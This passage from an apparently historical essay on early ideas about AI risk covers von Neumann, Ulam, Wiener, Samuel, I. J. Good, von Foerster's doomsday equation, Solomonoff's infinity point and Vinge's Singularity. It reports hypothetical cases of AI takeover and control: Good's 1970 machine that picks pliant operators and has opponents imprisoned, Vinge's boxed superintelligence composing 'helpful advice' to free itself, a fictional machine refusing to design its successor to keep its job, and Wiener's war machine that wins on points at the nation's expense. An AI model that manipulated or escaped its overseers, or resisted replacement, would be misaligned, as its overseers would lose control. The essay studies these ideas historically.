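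Climate control worried von Neumann more. He noted that burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. Dust from Krakatoa's 1883 eruption stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and if it had stayed for fifteen it might have cooled the world by six degrees. People could also melt ice sheets by coating them thinly with dark material, for roughly what it had cost to build the railways. Any country that changed its own weather would change other countries' weather too. He thought this could bind nations together more tightly than the threat of nuclear war, and also lead to new kinds of warfare. His remarks on Krakatoa describe the mechanism behind nuclear winter, but he was thinking of deliberate changes to the climate and did not consider smoke from burning cities.

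Banning the dangerous technologies looked like the obvious answer. Von Neumann gave several reasons why it would fail:

- Useful and harmful techniques depend on the same science. He called nuclear weapons "extreme members of a genus" that also includes useful ways of releasing energy.
- Attempts to separate them do not last. Military secrecy, which tries to do something similar, works for perhaps five years.
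- A country that broke the ban could gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. An authority strong enough to do that could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts.
- Industrial societies are too committed to invention to give it up before a disaster.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that fear of war would be enough to achieve it. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote. He saw no alternative to a long series of small, correct decisions, which would take patience, flexibility and intelligence. He took some hope from humanity's having come through earlier tests.

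Von Neumann's argument about bans is too sweeping. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government or giving up refrigerators. He could reply that industry found substitutes and that the chemicals had little military value. His reasoning applies best to technologies that give one country a large advantage over another. He also forecast free energy and control of the climate, neither of which has happened, although the warming he mentioned has continued.

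### Ulam's "essential singularity"

Von Neumann died in February 1957. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend for 25 years and a former colleague at Los Alamos, wrote an obituary for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, he recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam's sentence about this conversation later became famous, partly because Vernor Vinge quoted it.

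The words are Ulam's summary of an undated conversation, though later readers often treat them as von Neumann's. Ulam did not make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity". The sentence mentions neither intelligent machines nor human extinction. The passage before it is about the value of mathematics. Von Neumann had worried that people might stop caring about abstract science, and Ulam quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". In that context, the end of human affairs "as we know them" could as easily mean a change in what people care about as a disaster.

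"Essential singularity" has a technical meaning that both men knew. In any region around such a point, however small, a function of complex numbers comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. It therefore doesn't settle towards one value, or even head for infinity as 1/x does at zero. If Ulam meant the term strictly, he was describing a point at which trends stop being any guide, rather than one at which progress becomes infinite. He may equally have meant "essential" in its everyday sense.

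Ulam had already written the sentence by December 1957, when he sent a draft of the obituary to Robert Oppenheimer. The draft survives with their letters in Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958). Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word, which shows that he liked the obituary but is no evidence that he had heard von Neumann talk about a singularity.

On the next page Ulam wrote that his friend von Neumann had forecast the politics leading up to the Second World War, and much of the fighting, with amazing accuracy. After 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, which "proved fortunately wrong". Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of history, possibly because of his work on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. If so, the mistake is relevant to *Can We Survive Technology?*, whose case against bans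 also assumes that governments will seize any advantage they can.

### Wiener on machines that do what they are told

Norbert Wiener developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, from his wartime work on anti-aircraft guns (Bynum, *Norbert Wiener's Vision*). After the war he decided he had a duty to warn the public about where such work might lead. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than its makers.

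The first part of Wiener's argument is about speed. People may be able to understand everything a machine does, given enough time, but a fast machine could finish its task long before they managed it. Their criticism would come too late to matter, like a driver seeing a wall only after the car has hit it. An off switch helps only if the operator knows when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that a computer runs for maximum production. The owner can stop it at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he finds out six months late that nobody is buying the bottles.

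Wiener's evidence came from a program that learned to play checkers. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, then chooses the move with the highest score. A learning program also examines past games and changes the weights to fit the ones it won. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the checkers program could beat the man who wrote it. He took this as proof that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations. The program was still weak in the endgame, where it used the same strategy as in the middle of the game.

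Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and the rules of a game can leave out what matters most. Suppose a game awards one point for every enemy base destroyed, takes one away for every base lost, and ignores cities. An attack that destroys sixty bases but leads to the loss of fifty scores ten points, while a truce scores nothing. A machine trained on this game would choose the attack even if the enemy's reply killed most of the country's people. Wiener warned that a machine could win a "nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the nation's survival.

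This disaster could happen without a false alarm or a broken part, because the machine does exactly what its rules reward. Wiener compared it to the broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which carries water as ordered until the boy nearly drowns. If people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they must be sure beforehand that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". His concern is close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

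Making machines more capable would not solve this problem. Wiener pointed out that slave owners wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, and that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. As machines improved, he thought, the domination Butler had foreseen would come nearer. But he expected the human brain to remain better at some kinds of thinking for a long time, and his article does not describe a runaway series of machines designing machines. It mentions human extinction only as a result of nuclear war.

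### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the checkers program, and he answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel wrote, and it has no will of its own. Apart from an occasional malfunction, only what someone has put in comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. He argued that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that human will was an illusion.

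Samuel's reply is a good answer to Butler and to Turing's talk of machines taking control, because a program that adjusts its weights to win at checkers has no desire to rule anybody. His reply also puts responsibility on the people who choose a machine's task. But Wiener's bottle factory has no will either. It causes trouble by carrying out its owner's instruction, and the consequences of that instruction are what Samuel meant by derived intentions. Samuel wrote the rules by which his program learned, yet he could not foresee the moves that beat him. This did no harm in a board game, but the same lack of foresight could be fatal if a machine were in charge of missiles.

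Wiener did not think disaster was inevitable. When U.S. News & World Report asked him in the interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, he replied that the danger was real but was "essentially intellectual laziness". In his view, people did not bother to find out what machines could and could not do. Samuel similarly placed the fault with humans, but the two men drew opposite conclusions about how worried to be.

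Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the new field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on Wiener's work that he sent to a colleague nearly twenty years later, Samuel (1981) described the later warnings as an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. By then computers had done a great deal of good, and no learning machine controlled a nuclear arsenal. But nine months earlier, a faulty chip had put nonexistent Soviet missiles on the screens at NORAD. This was the kind of occasional malfunction that Samuel had set aside in 1960, and it does not support Wiener's theory, because the warning system had not learned anything or pursued a mistaken goal.

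## 1951 to 1985: the intelligence explosion and the mathematics of runaway growth

In papers he wrote between 1951 and 1965, I. J. Good worked out what would happen if machines designed their own successors, which neither Turing nor Wiener did. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the same period other scientists wrote equations for growth that feeds on itself, and in some of them the growing quantity reaches infinity on a definite date.

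### From a book review to an explosion

Good was Turing's chief statistician for much of the war. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that the two men discussed intelligent machines between games of chess. Good (1951) reviewed a book by Douglas Hartree, the physicist who told BBC listeners that computers follow instructions blindly. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, he suggested that a machine would probably become the intellectual superior of a human once it "could do its own programming". Good later cited this remark as an early statement of the intelligence explosion, but it describes only a threshold. A machine that could rewrite its own program might improve itself once and then stop.

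Von Neumann had already come closer to the idea. In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, he argued that machines below a critical level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above that level, the process could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes the passage as one that nearly anticipates the intelligence explosion. Von Neumann was thinking about how machines might reproduce and evolve as living things do, and a more complex machine is not necessarily a more intelligent one.

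Good made the connection in a December 1958 lecture at IBM on the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's network of simple artificial neurons that could learn to recognise patterns. In the printed version, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work "designing an even better machine", and an "explosion" would follow. People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The outcome could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the situation. Good thought it was important to give them the aim of serving people. This first full version of the argument, published a year before Wiener's article on the purposes we put into machines, already included the danger of extinction.

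### A summit meeting of machines

In 1962 Good helped to edit *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of unproven ideas. His own chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, explains how he expected people to build the first such machine. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, with only about a million of them in human form. From this, Good concluded that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

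This reasoning uses how long evolution took as a measure of difficulty. That is doubtful, because natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to breed, and lizards have done well for a very long time without becoming much more intelligent.

In Good's account, the next stage would be an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before it. Medicine would make major advances every month. The machines would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing efficient robots, so they would also have to give political and economic advice. Good joked that people would take the advice if it came from boxes that looked impressive enough.

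Good also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as companies and countries can grow too large. In that case, the main hope of an explosion would lie in breeding human geniuses. Good thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling. In a note after the essay, an editor objected that some problems might be so hard that even a very intelligent machine would take a long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, is dated, but the objection is reasonable.

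Good proposed resolving the Cold War by letting the machines negotiate. He wanted the world to have only one of these "oracles" eventually, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably" decide to connect themselves into a single machine. Good called this a possible route to world government. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

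Von Neumann had argued that a world authority could exist only after nations had settled their conflicts. Good hoped that the machines would settle the conflicts themselves, but he gave no reason why machines built by rival governments would merge rather than try to defeat each other. Wiener's imaginary war machine scored points for destroying enemy bases, so it would have had no reason to negotiate.

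Other writers of the 1960s were less hopeful. In a 1966 passage quoted by lukeprog, Cade argued that a government that kept information from its machine would get worse advice, while one that told it everything would in effect hand it the country. But any nation led by a superior intelligence would soon dominate the others, so somebody would build such a machine. Cade expected this competition to end in a single dictatorship over the Earth. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, also describes a race between the superpowers that ends with a computer in control of the planet.

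### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known paper grew out of talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and in January 1963. He finished the first draft that April. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not explain what humanity needed saving from. He wrote only that the machines might solve problems "created by microbes and men" and would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. Barrat suggests that Good had the nuclear arms race in mind, which is plausible because Good later connected the sentence with the Cold War.

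Most of the paper is about memory, meaning and the brain. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph, which contains five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
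4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are almost true by definition. One gap is that Good compared the machine with individual people, whereas large teams design computers and build on earlier teams' work. A machine could be better at design than any single engineer and still worse than the whole profession.

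The fourth step does not follow from the third. Suppose a machine with an intelligence of 100 designs one of 150, which designs one of 175, which designs one of 187.5, so that each improvement is half the size of the last. Every machine in this series designs a better one, but intelligence never reaches 200. To get an explosion, Good also had to assume that improvements would not shrink too quickly, that someone would keep paying for the new machines, and that people or machines could build each design in a reasonable time.

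Good answered two practical objections. One came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that even a selfish machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The other came from B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man when it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought that for double the cost it could probably be made ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence for this figure, which matters because a steep rise in the cost of each further improvement would prevent an explosion.

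Good also suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth one "megakeynes", a million times the £100 billion or more that an economist had estimated John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world. He warned, however, that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value could be negative. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes to build it, so on these figures the project would be worth the money even if its chance of success were only slightly better than one in a billion. But if the machine could do as much harm as good, the cost of building it hardly matters, and the decision depends on whether success is more likely than disaster.

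Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was more cautious than his guess of 1978 but still too early. He predicted the method more accurately. He expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and to learn partly from rewards and punishments, which is roughly how developers train today's leading AI systems. He was wrong to expect its neurons to communicate through tiny radio transmitters.

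### Good changes his mind

Many people who quote the paragraph leave out the proviso in the fifth step. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to explain how to control it, and did not claim to know how himself. People would have to trust the machine's explanation, which they could safely do only if they already knew that the machine was docile.

In 1970 Good explained why an off switch would not be enough. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine recommends that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed, and if necessary imprisoned or executed. Wiener's factory owner noticed the problem too late to use his off switch, but Good's operators fail because the machine has chosen them. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines as they watch that of politicians.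 He proposed an association to study the subject and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

Good also imagined a world in which machines had replaced humanity. If the machines were not conscious, their society would be complex, but nobody would be there to find it interesting. He thought its value would be zero, which was still better than the negative value of many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery. By this reasoning, human extinction is not the worst possible outcome, a view very different from Schell's.

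In 1982 he returned to the question of how to give a machine good aims. Philosophers had failed to agree about ethics after 2,500 years, so he suggested that one approach might be to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it to solve the problem. This approach has the same flaw as his 1965 proviso, because a machine with bad aims might give a bad answer.

Barrat is the source for the last version of Good's view. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Good wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, his longtime assistant and friend, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. In it Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible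 for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings."

The evidence for this reversal is a single document described by one author, Barrat, though he quotes it directly and the meaning is clear. Barrat calls the reversal a U-turn. Good had already mentioned extermination in 1959, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machines' effect would be good or bad, so the change was in how likely he thought disaster was. His reason in 1998 was that rivalry between nations would prevent anyone from stopping the machines, whereas in 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to end the rivalry between their makers.

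### When does growth run away?

Good never wrote an equation for his explosion, but a simple one shows what the fourth step of his argument requires. Let I be the intelligence of the best designers, on a scale where it starts at 1, and let t be the time in years. Then:

dI/dt = c · I^k

The left-hand side is the speed of progress. The number c sets the speed at the start, and k determines how much progress speeds up as the designers improve. When intelligence doubles, the speed of progress rises by a factor of about 1.4 if k is 0.5, by 2 if k is 1, and by 4 if k is 2. Two opposing effects determine k. Better designers find improvements more quickly, but improvements get harder to find because the easiest come first.

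If c is 0.1, intelligence grows at first by 10 per cent a year, and the solutions are (1 + 0.05t)² for k = 0.5, e^(0.1t) for k = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t) for k = 2.

| Years from the start | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | none |

With k at 0.5, intelligence keeps rising for ever, but the growth rate falls to about 6.7 per cent a year after ten years and continues to fall. With k at 1, growth is exponential, at a constant 10 per cent a year. For any k above 1, the growth rate rises and intelligence becomes infinite after 10/(k − 1) years, which is five years if k is 3, twenty if it is 1.5 and a hundred if it is 1.1. Chalmers's series of machines, each taking half as long to design as the one before, corresponds to k = 2.

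After five years, the values in the first two columns of the table are still close. Someone measuring progress over that period with a 10 per cent error could not tell which curve it was following, although one eventually leads to a total twelve times larger than the other. Early progress is therefore weak evidence about k. Researchers have since tried to estimate the returns to research, which correspond to k here, from the records of software and other technologies.

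Growth can be explosive without ever becoming infinite. Turing's atomic pile, in which each idea sets off more than one other on average, would follow the middle column. So does a nuclear bomb, which is explosive because its reaction doubles extremely quickly. If k were 1 and c were 5, intelligence would multiply by 148 in a year, leaving humans far behind, as Good predicted. His conclusion depends on how fast progress starts as well as on whether it accelerates.

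The equation also assumes that intelligence is a quantity like length, so that one mind can have exactly twice as much as another. IQ scores only rank people against one another. On a scale that rises by one point whenever I doubles, the exponential curve becomes a straight line. Philosophers later raised this among their objections to the whole argument.

No real process could follow the k = 2 curve to the end. The first doubling takes five years, and each one after that takes half as long as the last. After thirty doublings, the next would have to take about 0.15 seconds. After sixty, it would have to take about 0.14 billionths of a second, in which light travels four centimetres. A room-sized computer could not send a message from one end to the other in that time, let alone design and build its successor, so k or c would have to fall long before then.

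The mathematics does not show how far a real process could follow the curve before departing from it, which might happen after two doublings or after twenty.

### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

A curve of this kind once fitted real data very well. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper on world population in *Science*. Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply for a while and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster's group suggested that human population growth might instead speed up as numbers rose, because people can communicate and a larger population could cooperate better against nature.

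They collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula, in which t is the calendar year:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the notation above, this growth has a k of about 2.01. The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of 7 per cent. The population would become infinite when t reached 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, and at any time before then it would double in about half the years remaining. They calculated that Napoleon, using the figures available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

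The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The population scientist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, points this out and notes that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. The paper also predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, with slightly more than two children per family. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, regards this kind of self-regulation as the paper's real subject.

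The formula worked surprisingly well for three decades. It gives about 5 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still higher than the formula predicted in 1994. After that, the formula's figures became far too high. It gives 27 billion for 2020, when the population was just under 8 billion, and 179 billion for mid-November 2025. On 13 November 2026, as Gibbs reported, there were somewhat more than 8 billion people, and many governments were worried about low birth rates.

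The growth rate showed that the formula was failing long before the total population did. The formula required the rate to keep rising, but it peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s. The population had been growing faster than the formula predicted, so the total stayed close to the curve for another quarter of a century after the rate began to fall.

*End of the world in 2026?*, a physics blog post, says the formula failed because it left out finite resources. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Cohen's explanation fits the history better, because birth rates fell most in countries with plenty of food. Growing populations did keep producing more knowledge and wealth, but people stopped using that wealth to raise more children. The same thing could happen in an intelligence explosion if the owners of computers chose not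 to spend their new wealth on more computers.

The blog post also lets readers adjust the formula. If they move the infinity to about 2100 and change the exponent, the curve still fits the data reasonably well, so the date was never as certain as the small margin of error suggested. Von Foerster's group cheerfully pointed out that the curve also fails when extended into the past, where it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

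### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff applied the same kind of mathematics to machines in 1985. He had attended the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, writes that in 1960 he invented algorithmic probability, a general theory of how to predict from data.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described a series of milestones that began with the Dartmouth meeting. The next was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take one to fifty years. Then would come machines that could read English and machines that could usefully work on improving themselves, which existing programs had failed to do. The General Problem Solver of the 1950s could not improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had not devised good rules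 of thumb for itself. After that, Solomonoff expected a machine with roughly human ability in science and mathematics, then machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and finally machines many times more capable than that community. These last stages address the gap in Good's definition by distinguishing a machine that can outperform one scientist from one that can outperform them all.

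His model of the final stage has two equations. Let c now stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people and starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the amount spent each year on new machines:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The first equation means that the community grows according to how much people spend and how much computing power the money buys. The second means that prices fall faster when more researchers are working on computers. In 1985 the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that a community of the original size would keep up that pace, which makes A equal to 0.1733. Twice as many researchers would halve the cost in two years. Combining the equations gives:

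dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the term with c² dominates and the community grows with k = 2. For any positive level of spending, it therefore becomes infinite in a finite time, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If R is 1, enough to buy a whole community's worth of machines every year at the starting price, this takes between four and five years. If R is 0.1, it takes about eleven years. If R is 0.01, it takes between twenty-one and twenty-two years, only seventeen years longer than with a hundred times the spending.

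To make a forecast, he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost a hundred billion dollars. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about a hundred million dollars by 2025. With spending of ten million dollars a year, R would be 0.1 and the infinity point would come in about 2036, as long as someone had worked out the software by then.

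Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities like this in science usually mean that the equations break down near that point. He still thought it "very likely" that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. But his own equation makes this doubtful, because it puts most of that growth close to the infinity point, where he thought such equations usually break down. With R at 0.1, the community reaches ten times its original size only about fourteen months before that point, and a hundred times only six weeks before.

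He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper. It had done so because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits, but he admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend. The assumption that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast is at least as questionable. Chip companies employed far more researchers in 2010 than in 1970, and the pace of improvement did not speed up to match. His spending assumption was much too low, since the largest AI companies now spend ten million dollars in less than a day. In his model, though, extra money matters less than how much each additional researcher contributes.

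In an afterthought, Solomonoff wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of a humanlike machine by a factor of three to ten, but that another error might cancel this out. Human scientists share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could share all their information in full detail. A machine with a hundred times the capacity of one scientist might therefore achieve much more than a hundred separate scientists.

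Solomonoff expected the result to be a severe shock. He listed major developments of the previous hundred years, including relativity, aeroplanes, fusion bombs and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. He used nuclear energy as an example of how badly people manage a new technology even when they have decades to think about it. Its military use had been expensive and hard to control, and had brought no security. He did not mention extinction. He hoped the machines would explain their inventions and predict the consequences. If people could not understand a new technology even with the machines' help, he thought they would be foolish to use it. That advice would be hard to follow if a rival country was already using the technology.

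## 1983 to 2013: Vernor Vinge names the Singularity and ranks it against nuclear war

In the 1980s most people knew of dangerous computers from novels and films, in which the computers usually controlled missiles. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970, the United States gives a computer full control of its nuclear weapons. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, the two join forces, and they launch missiles when people try to separate them. Good had imagined much the same merger in 1962 as a route to world government.

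The computers in *WarGames* (1983) and *The Terminator* (1984) are dangerous mainly because they control nuclear weapons. In *WarGames*, the US military puts a computer in charge of launching missiles because too many officers failed to turn their keys in a drill. A teenager breaks into the system and starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer nearly fires real missiles. It stops after it simulates every war it can and finds that nobody wins. In *The Terminator*, a defence network decides that all humans are its enemy, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors.

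Audiences tended to assume that a nuclear war had caused any ruined world in fiction. Brians (2016) notes in *Nuclear Holocausts* that many readers think two stories by Stephen Vincent Benét and Walter Van Tilburg Clark take place after an atomic war, although they were published in 1937 and 1942, before anyone had built an atomic bomb.

### A nuclear war in between

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, became well known as a writer with *True Names* (1981), a story about hackers in a virtual world. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote about the idea in a column of about 900 words in *Omni* magazine.

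The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints the main passage. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". He thought this prospect already troubled science fiction writers, because it made a realistic interstellar future impossible to imagine. He wrote that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead "needs a nuclear war in between" to keep the world intelligible.

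Vinge was describing a problem of plot. A novelist who wants recognisable people in the year 2200 has to explain why nobody built a greater mind before then. A war that destroyed the laboratories would explain it, but only until the survivors' descendants could rebuild them. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge solved the problem more durably by changing the laws of physics. The galaxy in that novel has zones that limit how intelligent anything can become, and Earth lies in one where machines can never become very intelligent.

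### The paper of 1993

NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor the symposium at which Vinge set out the whole argument, in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He described four ways it could happen:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
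- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman mind.
- People become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought having several routes was a further reason for confidence. If each of the four had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, at least one would have about a 94 per cent chance of succeeding. But he wrote that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the figure would fall to 75 per cent.

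Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates mostly on the steady improvement of hardware. They also depended on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knew. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people assumed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every eighteen months to two years, a gap of a thousand would take fifteen to twenty years to close, and a gap of ten billion would take fifty to sixty-six, well past 2030.

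Vinge thought the larger gap might be real. If so, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Some machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". He died in March 2024, six years before the end of his forecast period.

Vinge explained what would follow by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mainly by natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. Humans can imagine an action's results before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Minds that could run such simulations even faster would surpass humans in the same way, and could then create still more intelligent successors. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of this runaway but missed its most disturbing consequence, that a machine like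 the one Good described would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

### Fast minds and deep minds

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had suggested confining such machines and using their results safely. Vinge replied by imagining a person locked in a house, with only a limited connection to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, he argued, the prisoner would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. Ten years for the prisoner would be a little over five minutes for the masters. If they accepted one message a day, the prisoner would have about 2,700 years to compose each one.

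The masters could still ignore the advice, and a confined machine that knew little about the outside world might not learn much more by thinking longer. But masters who ignored all its advice would have no reason to keep the machine. Vinge raised a similar difficulty about building rules into a machine's mind, like Isaac Asimov's laws for his fictional robots. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, so competitors would prefer the dangerous version.

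The prisoner in the house has what Vinge called "weak superhumanity", a human mind running at high speed. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. To show the difference, he asked whether a sped-up dog's mind would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He thought most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to what would happen.

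Vinge called the physical extinction of the human race "one possibility", though perhaps not the most frightening. He did not explain how it would happen or estimate its probability. He thought the new minds might keep creatures of roughly human intelligence to do narrow jobs inside larger systems, and pointed to the way people treat animals. Even the best outcome troubled him, because a mind that lived for ever would have to keep growing until it had little in common with the person it had once been.

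Vinge had hoped that the third route, which he called intelligence amplification, would be safer than building an artificial mind, since people would take part in the change themselves. He proposed research on better links between people and computers, including chess tournaments for teams made up of both. By the end of the paper he was no longer sure this route was safer, because amplifying a few individuals could create a sinister elite. He also thought that humans had evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind designed from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one.

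### Could governments stop it?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He argued that the work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he thought, that a ban would only ensure that somebody else made it first. Von Neumann had made a similar argument about dangerous technologies in general in 1955.

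Nuclear weapons also offer an advantage to whoever builds them, yet governments can evidently give up some of that advantage even when rivals keep theirs. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Most of the rest have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and accept inspections. Six days before Vinge's symposium opened, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and then dismantled them. The world also has far fewer warheads than it had in the 1980s.

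However, no agreement prevented the first bomb, or stopped the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China from following the United States. Arms control has only limited how many countries have nuclear weapons and how many each keeps. Vinge thought a single superhuman machine would be enough to end the human era, so a treaty that worked as well as nuclear arms control would still have failed. Computers would also have been harder to inspect than bombs, because bombs need scarce materials, while anyone in 1993 could buy a computer in a shop. And a military advantage can tempt governments to cheat even after they sign. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and went on to run a huge secret programme.

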